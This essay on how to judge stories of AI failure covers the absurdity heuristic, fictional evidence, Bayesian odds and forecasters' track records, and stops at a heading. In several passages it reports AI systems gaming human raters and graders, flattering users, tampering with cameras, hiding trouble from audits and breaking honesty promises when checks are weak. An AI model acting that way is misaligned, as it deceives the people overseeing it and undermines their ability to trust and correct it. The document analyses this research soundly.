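# The absurdity heuristic and fictional evidence in judging AI failure stories

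## What an AI failure story is and how people judge it

An AI failure story is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could do serious harm, offered as a reason to doubt that the system is safe. Researchers write these stories to find faults in a safety method before anyone relies on it, and versions of them reach the public through newspapers, books and parliamentary hearings. Most describe events that have not happened, or have happened only in part, so readers cannot look up whether a story is correct and have to judge the story itself.

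That judgement can go wrong in two opposite directions. Films and novels have shown artificial beings turning on their makers for more than a century, and many failure stories sound like those plots. Some readers dismiss a story because of this resemblance, which is one use of the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that a claim which sounds strange is probably false. Others find the story more likely because they have seen similar events in fiction. They treat those invented events as if someone had observed them, which is called relying on fictional evidence. To judge fairly, a reader needs to separate what a story claims from how it sounds, and needs a way to work out how far each feature of the story should change their mind.

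### Mechanism and surface features

The mechanism of a failure story is its chain of causes: what the developers did, what the system came to do as a result, and why nobody stopped it. Its surface features are the wording, imagery and characters, which a teller can change without changing the mechanism. A rough test is to alter one feature and see whether the events would change. Giving the machine a red eye would not change them, but making it resent its makers would, because a grudge would lead to harm in situations where the original chain of causes would not. A description of the machine's motives can therefore be part of the mechanism even when it reads like decoration.

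Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a full-length AI failure story by a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. In it, machine-learning systems come to run factories, investment funds and armies, and people who can no longer follow the details judge the systems by results. The early failures are visible. For example, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Each time, people add sensors and audits and penalise whatever these catch. This process produces systems that are very good at preventing any report of trouble, and when the monitoring finally breaks down, the reports do not show it.

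Christiano then goes through ways to vary the story. In his view, it hardly matters how much the systems rely on planning or deduction, but the speed of change matters a great deal, since a slower transition would give people time to solve the problems. A sceptic can dispute each of these claims about which causes matter without any opinion on how the story sounds. Christiano did not offer the story as his forecast. He deliberately made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

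### Builders and breakers

One style of safety research uses such stories routinely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described alternating between thinking of a training method that might keep an AI from deceiving its developers and thinking of a plausible story about how that method fails. In one method he considered, an AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters' own. Some plans gather influence in ways the raters cannot see, and enough influence makes it possible to tamper with the cameras. Faked footage can look better than any real future, so a search for the best-rated plan ends in a fake. Christiano thought this was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and the story was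 enough for him to look for another method.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the routine as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The danger is that the camera could keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: teach the AI to answer questions about the vault, using only cases in which people are sure of the answer.
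2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail, by specifying how the AI and the humans each model the world.
3. The builder describes the behaviour that training ought to produce in that case, namely that the AI reports what its own model implies about the diamond.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that training could produce instead. The AI might answer as a human viewer of the video would, which gives the same answers in every training case and the wrong one as soon as the tampering is good enough to fool a human.
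5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, for instance by demanding more detail until an inconsistency turns up.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must find a new case. Otherwise, the builder must find a new strategy. For a counterexample to count, the breaker must show that the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and has the knowledge to give the right one.

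A failure story can be rejected if its mechanism doesn't work. In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells of an AI that predicts everything by simulating the physical world at the level of atoms. He found the story inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. He replaced the perfect simulation with a cruder one, and the original difficulty came back. He did not object to the story for being exotic. He expects stories to feel stranger as they become more concrete, and he accepts this unless they contradict something he has reason to believe about the world.

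This bar is intentionally low. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible. That suits a researcher who wants a method that holds up in the worst case. But a regulator or customer deciding what to do about an actual system needs to know how probable the failure is, and an improbable story can still win every round of the game.

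The same discussion contains a small dispute about the word "strange". Christiano had called deliberate deception by an AI "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One commenter said that such behaviour seemed entirely natural to expect, and another that "strange" was an odd name for what happens by default. Christiano changed the sentence but kept his intuition, comparing the failure to an unzipping program that lets a malicious file record the user's keystrokes. Careless code allows this by default, but competent programmers should be able to rule it out. Everyone in the exchange had much the same behaviour in mind but disagreed about whether it was strange, which suggests that strangeness depends at least partly on what the reader is used to.

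### One story, told twice

A smaller relative of the camera story makes a better test case, because it needs no vaults or armies. In technical words:

> A developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, using scores from human raters. In training, the answers that earn high ratings are nearly always the ones that do what the raters want, so training can produce a model that pursues the ratings themselves. That model does what the raters want when they check closely, but when checks are weak it produces work that only looks good, which earns the same rating.

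As the plot of a film:

> A famous company unveils an artificial mind that has studied its judges until it knows exactly what delights them. While they watch, it is gentle and tireless, and they adore it. Then the judges grow tired and stop looking closely, and it begins to fake its work while remaining as pleasant as before.

The film and the technical version share the same mechanism. In some cases, the ratings differ from what the raters want, and training produces a model that follows the ratings. The difference stays hidden when the model is checked closely and shows when checking is weak. The two versions differ in style, with a smile and some adoration added in the film and a textbook tone in the technical version.

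Some evidence from training bears on how likely the mechanism is. A mild instance of the first step occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal, which together with other changes probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The flattery was visible throughout, so the case does not support the later steps, in which the behaviour changes depending on how well it is checked.

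The best-known experiment with human raters is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on stand-ins for human judgement and then asked people to check the answers under time pressure. On questions about long passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the scores never saw the passages at all, so training could hardly teach correctness, though it could still teach a model to sound correct. When they repaired the one setting they tested and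 switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the gaming of the scores disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

More recent evidence bears on the second step. A model that pursues its score behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the score rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty;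 in the other, the two are reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had been taught the grader rewards. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when taught that the grader rewards completion and 9 per cent when taught that it rewards honesty, compared with 40 and 24 per cent for an early version.

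That is good evidence that training can produce a model that follows its score against its developers' wishes. However, the graders were software, so extending the result to human raters is an inference. Højmark and colleagues also argue that such a model would fail where oversight is absent or flawed, which is the last step of the ratings story, but they did not measure this in the experiment.

This evidence applies equally to the film version. Anyone who finds the textbook paragraph likely and the film plot silly, or the reverse, is reacting to how the story is told.

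### One cue, two directions

Suppose two people read the film version and both notice that it resembles things they have watched. The first concludes that somebody made it up, because deceitful machines are familiar from films. The second finds that the events come easily to mind, which tends to make them feel probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) describes the second reaction in people who hear a proposal to build a very smart AI and ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky suggests that they treat the film as an illustrative case from history, as though the war had happened on another planet, even though none of them believes the film is a prophecy.

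The same cue can lower belief in one reader and raise it in another, and it could do both to the same person on different days. These errors are hard for other people to spot. A low estimate of a story's probability may come from the cue or from a sound objection to the mechanism, and other people cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

### Heuristics, biases and odds

Responding to a cue is not in itself a mistake. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that substitutes an easily noticed cue for a fuller analysis, and people need many of them to get through a day. A bias is a systematic error, and a heuristic becomes one when people apply it where the cue predicts nothing, or let it outweigh better evidence. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) gives the example of a helium balloon. Hardly any objects fall upwards, so people are right at first to doubt a report of one that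 did. But someone who knows why objects fall can calculate that the balloon will rise, and continuing to doubt the report after that would be a bias.

Probability theory offers a way to say how much a cue is worth. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

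posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 2 per cent of the batteries in a warehouse are faulty, and a tester beeps for 90 per cent of faulty batteries and 10 per cent of sound ones. Before the test, the odds that a battery is faulty are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A beep is strong evidence of a fault, with a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. It raises the odds to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent, so the battery is still probably sound. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 batteries, 18 faulty ones and 98 sound ones will beep, and 18 out of 116 is about 16 per cent.

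Now suppose that a third of the faulty batteries have green casings, and so do a third of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a green casing is 1, so seeing one doesn't change the odds that a battery is faulty. A buyer may feel strongly about green batteries, perhaps because one once caught fire, but the colour is no evidence either way.

A heuristic is in effect a fixed guess at a likelihood ratio, made without counting cases. A reader who dismisses a failure story because it sounds like a film plot treats resemblance to fiction as evidence with a ratio below 1, and a reader who finds the story more believable because it is familiar treats it as evidence with a ratio above 1. If they share the same background knowledge, they cannot both be right, and if true and false failure stories resemble films equally often, both are wrong. For someone who has already read the technical version,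 a film-like retelling should leave the odds unchanged unless the choice of style reveals something about how careful the teller is, because sound and unsound mechanisms are equally easy to turn into film plots.

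## When strangeness is a good reason to doubt a claim

People who call a claim absurd usually react at once, without counting how often similar claims have turned out to be true. Sometimes this reaction is sound. A person who hears that a neighbour has built a perpetual-motion machine needs no time to doubt it. But people have also reacted this way to things that later became ordinary. Whether strangeness is a good reason to doubt a claim depends mostly on what else the listener knows, and on how much the listener lowers the claim's probability because it seems absurd.

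### Judging by what is typical

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Told that a man is shy and tidy, they tend to guess he is a librarian rather than a farmer, even where farmers are far more common. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the reverse, where people think an event is less probable the less it resembles what usually results from a situation.

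His examples are an egg that unscrambles itself, water flowing upwards, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. An egg that unscrambled itself would contradict what physicists know about heat and disorder, whereas a thinking machine merely had no precedent in 2007. Both sound absurd in much the same way, so a listener can't tell from the feeling which kind of claim they have heard.

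Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to a strange claim when it is part of a plan or a request. For example, the claim that a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold if you hand over your wallet may provoke a stronger reaction than the claim that somebody saw a little blue man in the street. He offers no experiment, but the stronger reaction would make sense. You could lose your wallet by believing the claim, and a person who wants the wallet has a motive to invent the blue man. Yudkowsky has noticed the same vehemence in objections to forecasts of future technology. It may be partly because such forecasts often come with a request for money or for a change of policy.

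In a 1913 fraud case, prosecutors accused the American radio inventor Lee de Forest of selling stock in an impossible venture, because he had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years". They called his statements absurd and deliberately misleading. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. The prosecutors were wrong about the technology, but an investor in 1913 had some excuse for doubt, because de Forest was selling shares and a layman had no way to work out whether his plan could work.

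### When the heuristic becomes a bias

Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which people misuse the absurdity heuristic. In the clearest, a calculation from known laws shows that a helium balloon will rise, and this ought to settle the matter. He thinks people still find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon go up.

The same can happen with evidence that is less certain than a law of physics. Suppose someone hears that studies have found no net effect from additional spending on medicine, and dismisses them because medicine obviously cures people. How to read the studies is disputed, but they concern the last few pounds spent. A health system can cure many people with the first pounds it spends and hardly anyone with the last, so the fact that medicine cures people doesn't contradict the studies. Someone who read them and found them badly done would have a proper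 objection, but someone who refuses to read them because the result sounds silly is relying only on the absurdity heuristic.

One commenter on the essay suggested that people might prefer the heuristic here because a sense of absurdity feels direct and reliable, while a long abstract argument can go wrong at any step. People who are bad at following such arguments have good reason to distrust their own attempts. That justifies some caution about the argument, though not ignoring it.

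The remaining circumstance matters most for forecasts. A sense of what is typical comes from experience, so it is useful only while the world keeps producing the same sort of events. Yudkowsky holds that over fifty years the world usually doesn't, so the future is usually "absurd" by present standards. Another commenter objected, fairly, that this assumes an answer to the open question of which features of the world last and for how long. Someone in 1900 would have been badly wrong to expect horses to pull most of the traffic in 1950, but right to expect that people would still marry, pay rent and argue over inheritances. A forecast that breaks a pattern deserves more doubt if the pattern has already survived a lot of change.

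A claim that breaks a very well-tested law in everyday conditions, like the neighbour's perpetual-motion machine, is much less likely to be true than one that only sounds odd. Yudkowsky points out that many 20th-century events would have seemed absurd to a Victorian, yet as far as anyone knows none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists stated it in 1850, and that it still holds only because they now count mass as a form of energy. So even a very well-tested law may need amending, but this amendment concerned conditions that nobody in 1850 had been able to study.

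### Does "absurd" do worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that, over the last few centuries, the heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy here means the probabilities a person would give with no information at all, usually taken as 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question. On this view, people who dismissed claims as absurd would have done better to give those probabilities instead.

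His evidence is that the events of those centuries would have sounded absurd beforehand. A commenter called this a highly self-selected sample, because it leaves out the absurd-sounding predictions that never came true. The commenter also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly come true. That is mildly encouraging about forecasting in general, but it doesn't show how the strangest predictions on the list turned out.

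A later commenter pointed out that "absurd" can mean either that a claim sounds strange or that its probability is tiny, perhaps below 1 in 1,000. The commenter strongly doubted that sounding strange is worthless as evidence, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it can never justify so low a probability by itself for a forecast decades ahead. Separating the two meanings resolves much of the disagreement, leaving the question of how much a claim's strangeness should lower its probability.

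A scoring rule makes the question precise. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who was certain and right receives no penalty. Someone who says 50 per cent receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. Someone who says 1 per cent receives a penalty of only 0.01 if the event doesn't happen but 4.61 if it does, which is as much as the total for about 460 correct dismissals.

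Now suppose, as one commenter did, that a person gives 1 per cent to every claim that sounds absurd, and that 10 per cent of these claims come true. The average penalties are:

- for saying 1 per cent: 0.1 × 4.605 + 0.9 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.47
- for saying 10 per cent: 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.33
- for saying 50 per cent: 0.69

The person is on the right side nine times out of ten and still does clearly worse than someone who says 10 per cent. The commenter's point was that "absurd" is a very strong bet, and people make it without feeling that they have risked anything. Even so, this overconfident person does much better than someone who says "I don't know" (0.47 against 0.69, where lower is better).

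For the coin-flip answer to win, more of the claims have to come true. If *q* is the share that do, the two answers are level when

*q* × 4.605 + (1 − *q*) × 0.0101 = 0.693

which gives *q* ≈ 0.149. So a person who says 1 per cent loses to a coin flip only when more than about 15 per cent of the claims come true. The bar drops as the dismissals become more extreme. For someone who says 1 in 1,000 it is about 10 per cent, and for someone who says one in a million it is about 5 per cent.

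Beating a coin flip also shows little, because 50 per cent is a strange way to express ignorance about a detailed claim. If three people name three different countries as the first to land a crew on Mars, at most one can be right, so nobody can sensibly give each of them even odds. A sensible person who knew nothing about the subject would give most detailed claims much less than 50 per cent before asking whether they sounded absurd.

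Yudkowsky's claim about history therefore depends on the share of absurd-sounding claims that came true, which he does not give. A list of famous vindications, however long, is not enough to calculate that share.

### Records that count the misses

The closest we have to such a figure comes from scoring science-fiction writers' predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wanted to answer people who doubt that anyone can foresee the distant future. He had a stake in the result, since he had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. To avoid picking forecasters famous for being right, he chose the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the research consultancy Arb to score their predictions.

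Arb's staff gathered 475 files, including essays, books and interviews, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Using software and their own reading, they collected every prediction they could find about technology or its effects. With help from contractors, they marked each one as right, wrong or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. On this scale, 1 means already generally known, 3 means speculative but in line with trends, 4 means ahead of the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 means "prescient", with no trend to go on. Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and his "difficult" ones are those rated 4 or 5. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases.

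| Author | All predictions, right–wrong | Share right | Difficult predictions, right–wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23–29 | 44% | 10–11 | 48% |
| Clarke | 129–148 | 47% | 14–10 | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19–41 | 32% | 1–16 | 6% |

In 1964, Asimov foresaw that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called their overall record "fine".

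These counts give a rough likelihood ratio for difficulty. Of the 171 predictions that came true, 25 (14.6 per cent) were difficult, compared with 37 (17.0 per cent) of the 218 that failed. The ratio is about 0.86, so learning that one of these predictions was difficult should hardly have changed a reader's mind about whether it would come true. The ratio varies widely between authors, though. For Clarke it is about 1.6, so his difficult predictions came true more often than his easy ones. For Heinlein it is about 0.13, which is strong evidence against a difficult prediction coming true, although it rests on a single difficult prediction that did.

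The score from the last section supports the same conclusion. A reader who had put every difficult prediction at 1 per cent would have had an average penalty of 1.86, far worse than the coin-flipper's 0.69. On Heinlein's predictions alone, the same reader would have averaged 0.28, much better than the coin-flipper. On this evidence, it matters a great deal who makes the strange prediction.

But difficulty is a poor measure of strangeness. Arb's file on Clarke contains a 1986 forecast of an "antideath" hormone treatment, which came out wrong and has a difficulty of 1, the rating for things people already knew. Another 1986 forecast, that space exploration would make no tangible progress up to 1993, came out right and has a difficulty of 4, though it hardly seems absurd. The scorers also knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty, and people more naturally call a prediction "prescient" if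 it came true. That could have pushed successes into the top of the scale and made difficult predictions look more accurate than they were.

Some of the verdicts are debatable too. Arb marked Clarke's 1960 prediction of three-dimensional printing as right and his prediction of surgeons operating from a world away as wrong, noting that such operations are "rare and dodgy". In 1986, Clarke described engineers working on computers that program computers, and he expected thousands of programmers to have to retrain. Arb scored that as wrong for 2019, but it would be much harder to call it wrong now. Many of the predictions had no date, so Arb assumed the author's average time horizon for them.

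People can judge the same predictions very differently. In 1997 the critic Justin Rye called Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate, while the science-fiction novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, judged them on the whole "both bold and accurate". In a more recent but very small check, *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven received the same score. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the model generally scored more harshly than Arb and Spicer had adjusted its instructions a few times to bring it closer to Arb.

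In 1967, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by that year. Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) uses ratings that Richard Albright collected in 2002 from eight experts with backgrounds in science and industry. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had come true. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging.

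Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading but concluded that they expected about that share to come true. They would accept odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a separate "less likely" list, so they must have put everything on the main list above 83 per cent. If they gave each forecast 90 per cent, their average penalty was about 1.31, and even at 83 per cent it was about 1.07. Either is much worse than the 0.69 they would have received for saying "I don't know" and giving every forecast 50 per cent. Two of the most respected forecasters of their time did this badly because they believed too much, and perhaps they should have found forecasts such as human hibernation more absurd.

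Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions, was also too ready to believe. According to Karnofsky, a 2020 assessment of his 1999 predictions about 2019 produced almost three times as many ratings of false or weakly false as of true or weakly true. That is a poor record, but giving each prediction a probability of 1 per cent would still have been a mistake.

None of these records settles the dispute with Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's later *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) explains that little can be learned from old forecasts because many are too vague to judge, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there is seldom a baseline to show how easy the predictions were. The records are also a poor test of the absurdity heuristic because they list claims that some informed person chose to put forward, and most claims that people laugh at never had that support.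 A fair test would start from a list of things that people at the time considered absurd. Kahn and Wiener listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would happen by 2000, or perhaps ever. Ten is too few, because even if 15 per cent of such claims eventually come true, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of a particular ten will.

Overall, the evidence supports moderate use of the absurdity heuristic, but not a habit of putting every bold forecast at 1 per cent. Heinlein's record suggests that strangeness can be a strong reason for doubt when the forecaster is careless.

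### Where the questions have to stop

Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* explains why people can't avoid the heuristic altogether by insisting on proper arguments. Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in his description, as long as Ireland. When a reader questioned this, he admitted that his main argument was the plan's absurdity, and asked what a better argument would look like.

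Someone who doubts Saudi Arabia's Neom project might calculate that it would cost ten times its budget. That calculation rests on the unproved assumption that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could study Saudi construction projects and show that no known saving comes close, but he would still be assuming that no secret Saudi programme has developed astonishing building methods. His only argument against the secret programme is that it would be absurd, and any other argument he found would have unproved premises of its own. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody can finish questioning all of them, so at some point everyone has to trust a judgement that something is too silly to pursue.

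When the aim is to persuade other people, Alexander thinks it is reasonable to stop arguing at the first step they accept. None of his intended readers believed in Neom, so he could stop at once. Readers who disagree need more argument. As a young man, he read a book that presented studies in favour of extrasensory perception, and when he looked for rebuttals he found only sceptics laughing at the idea. They may well have been right, but they didn't explain what was wrong with the studies.

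The rule does not help someone thinking alone, and Alexander finds Yudkowsky's three circumstances of limited use too. They cover cases where clear facts already contradict the feeling of absurdity, but do not tell a person without such facts whether to look for some.

Alexander's argument shows that the heuristic is unavoidable, but some stopping points are better than others. "A building that size is ridiculous" is a judgement about something with no close precedent. "Nobody builds ten times more cheaply than everyone else" is also a judgement about what is typical, but it rests on thousands of construction projects, and people have had a strong incentive to find exceptions. Each step down the chain takes some work, but it is worth taking if it replaces an untested sense of what is typical with one tested against many cases. The evolution sceptic in Alexander's essay, who is sure that monkeys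 can't turn into humans, stops at a judgement drawn from a single lifetime, although the theory concerns millions of years.

Alexander offers four partial remedies, which he calls parts of a mediocre answer. One is to practise calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. If a third of the things you call 1 per cent likely happen, you are dismissing claims too early. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, puts probabilities on what its grants will achieve and checks them later, partly because there is some evidence that this improves accuracy over time. But someone who had given every prediction in Arb's table a 44 per cent chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated and still had no idea which ones to believe. Learning from forecasts that take 30 years to resolve is also slow, so people have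 to practise on shorter ones, and nobody can be sure that the skill carries over to longer ones.

Another remedy is to listen when someone you trust asks you to look again. Alexander dislikes the idea that rationality is purely a social process, which he compares to telling a child with a maths problem to ask a grown-up, but he thinks anyone who really reconsiders when given the facts is already doing better than almost everybody. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives some support for this remedy and for calibration practice. The project ran large tournaments on world events, and its best forecasters benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and spent more time deliberating and revising. But most of its questions resolved within about a year, and such forecasts seldom require taking a really strange idea seriously.

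Alexander also recommends occasionally picking something you are absolutely certain of and checking it thoroughly. One person's checks will rarely find anything, but if a great many people do this, somebody should find the claims that everyone has wrongly dismissed and can then tell the rest.

Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim has come up at all. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea without much thought, because nothing pointed to that number. Neom deserves some scrutiny because a government has announced it and plans to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss the plan, Alexander has to explain why a government would do that for an impossible city. He finds this easy, since he thinks the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admits that this is uncomfortably close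 to explaining away a belief by describing the believer, a way of arguing he hates. If the government would have announced the city whether or not anyone could build it, the announcement is no evidence that anyone can. Even then, Alexander still needs the construction costs as evidence against the city.

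## Rejecting a failure story because it resembles science fiction

Alexander was uneasy about dismissing Neom by describing the man behind it. Critics of AI failure stories often do something similar when they explain where a story came from instead of what is wrong with it. The usual version is a single remark, "you've been watching too many films", which compresses an argument with three steps:

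1. The story resembles a film.
2. The person telling it therefore got it from films.
3. It is therefore false.

### From resemblance to falsehood

A story about AI failure usually does resemble science fiction, but the resemblance is little reason to reject it. Writers have shown machines that rebel, break down, obey too literally or are misused, so almost any account of an AI doing serious harm will resemble some film or novel. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Both ideas have been film plots for decades. The resemblance matters more when it extends to the cause of the failure. A story in which a machine comes to resent its makers has the same cause as many films, while one in which a model learns to cheat because its training rewarded cheating may share only the outcome.

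The second step fails if the influence ran the other way, or if a novelist and a researcher reached the same idea separately. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a very critical survey of speculation about AI, describes ideas moving in both directions between science fiction and technology. The mathematician Jack Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who saw the film before reading Good's paper and called the paper a film plot would be wrong about which came first. Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because two pupils can reach the right answer separately. Similarly, a detail that makes sense only on screen, such as a machine that explains its plan while there is still time to stop it, would be better evidence of borrowing from films than a general resemblance.

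The third step fails even when the borrowing is certain. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. He later said he wanted to keep his patent on the idea secret because he knew from Wells what it would mean. His fear was correct, though it came partly from a novel. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a fictional origin doesn't make a claim false.

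Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans are bad because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

But the origin of a belief is sometimes the best evidence available. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot judge the move it recommends can still trust it, because they know how the program searches for moves. Most readers of AI failure stories similarly cannot check whether a training method would produce the behaviour in the story. They rely partly on the people telling it, so it matters how those people came to believe it.

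### Debunking explanations

A more careful critic doesn't have to claim that the story is false. If people would tell stories about machines turning on humanity whether or not the danger were real, because the stories are exciting or profitable, then the fact that somebody is telling one now is weak evidence of danger. This is a debunking explanation, which explains why people believe a claim in a way that would apply whether or not the claim were true.

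A belief can be justified even if the fact believed plays no part in explaining why anyone believes it. *Epistemology of debunking II* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, summarises an example from the philosopher Roger White. People reasonably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause a belief today. Most AI failure stories are about the future, so requiring the fact to help explain the belief would make nearly all of them unjustified, along with every weather forecast.

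Finding the cause of a belief isn't enough to reject it either. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an example. He remembers that a friend's baby is named Owen, so he believes the baby is a boy. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a researcher may fear a certain failure because she once watched a model fail that way.

Bourget and Mendelovici argue in *Debunking Debunking* that probability gives the best account of debunking. On their view, people lose a justification for a belief when they learn that the justification is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false, which means its likelihood ratio is 1. They also point out that a belief with an irrelevant cause can still have independent support.

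Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. She hears several researchers warn about it and raises her estimate to 30 per cent, which means she has treated their warnings as nearly four times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. She then learns that these researchers would have given the same warnings in any case. The warnings are therefore equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so she should go back to 10 per cent. She has no reason to go lower, because she has learned nothing about the danger itself.

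The mechanism in a failure story can have evidence of its own, even if the story resembles science fiction. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, copies of o3 broke a promise far more often when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A public appetite for stories about deceitful machines cannot explain that result, so a critic who wants to undermine it has to find fault with the experiment.

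### How far resemblance should lower an estimate

Resemblance to fiction can cancel the support that a warning gave for a danger. It can even be evidence against the danger if people describe unreal dangers in film-like terms more often than real ones. They plausibly do, because a real danger often produces accident reports and measurements to talk about, while someone describing an unreal one may have only a dramatic story.

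Suppose a reader starts at 10 per cent, and that people describe 40 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of unreal ones in film-like terms. The likelihood ratio of a film-like description is 40/60, or 2/3, and the odds become

1/9 × 2/3 = 2/27

Of 1,000 such dangers, 100 are real and 900 are not. People describe 40 of the real ones and 540 of the others in film-like terms, so the probability that a danger described this way is real is 40 out of 580, or about 7 per cent.

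Nobody has measured these shares, so the figures here only illustrate the size of the effect. For resemblance alone to lower the reader's estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, unreal dangers would have to sound like films eleven times as often as real ones. Resemblance can't justify lowering her estimate to zero, because some real dangers, such as the atomic bomb, have sounded like fiction.

Readers can easily overdo the adjustment by making it more than once. If ten film-like headlines all repeat one person's warning, their shared style is a single piece of evidence and justifies only one reduction. A reader who reduces the odds by a third for each headline will end at about 0.2 per cent. Readers also have to adjust in both directions. With these figures, 60 real dangers and 360 unreal ones get a dull description, so a dull description should raise the estimate from 10 to about 14 per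 cent. Someone who marks down exciting stories but never marks up dull ones will make estimates that are too low on average.

Evidence about the mechanism can easily outweigh this. If the reader at 7 per cent sees an experimental result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, her odds rise to 10 to 27, a probability of about 27 per cent.

### The critics of September and October 2026

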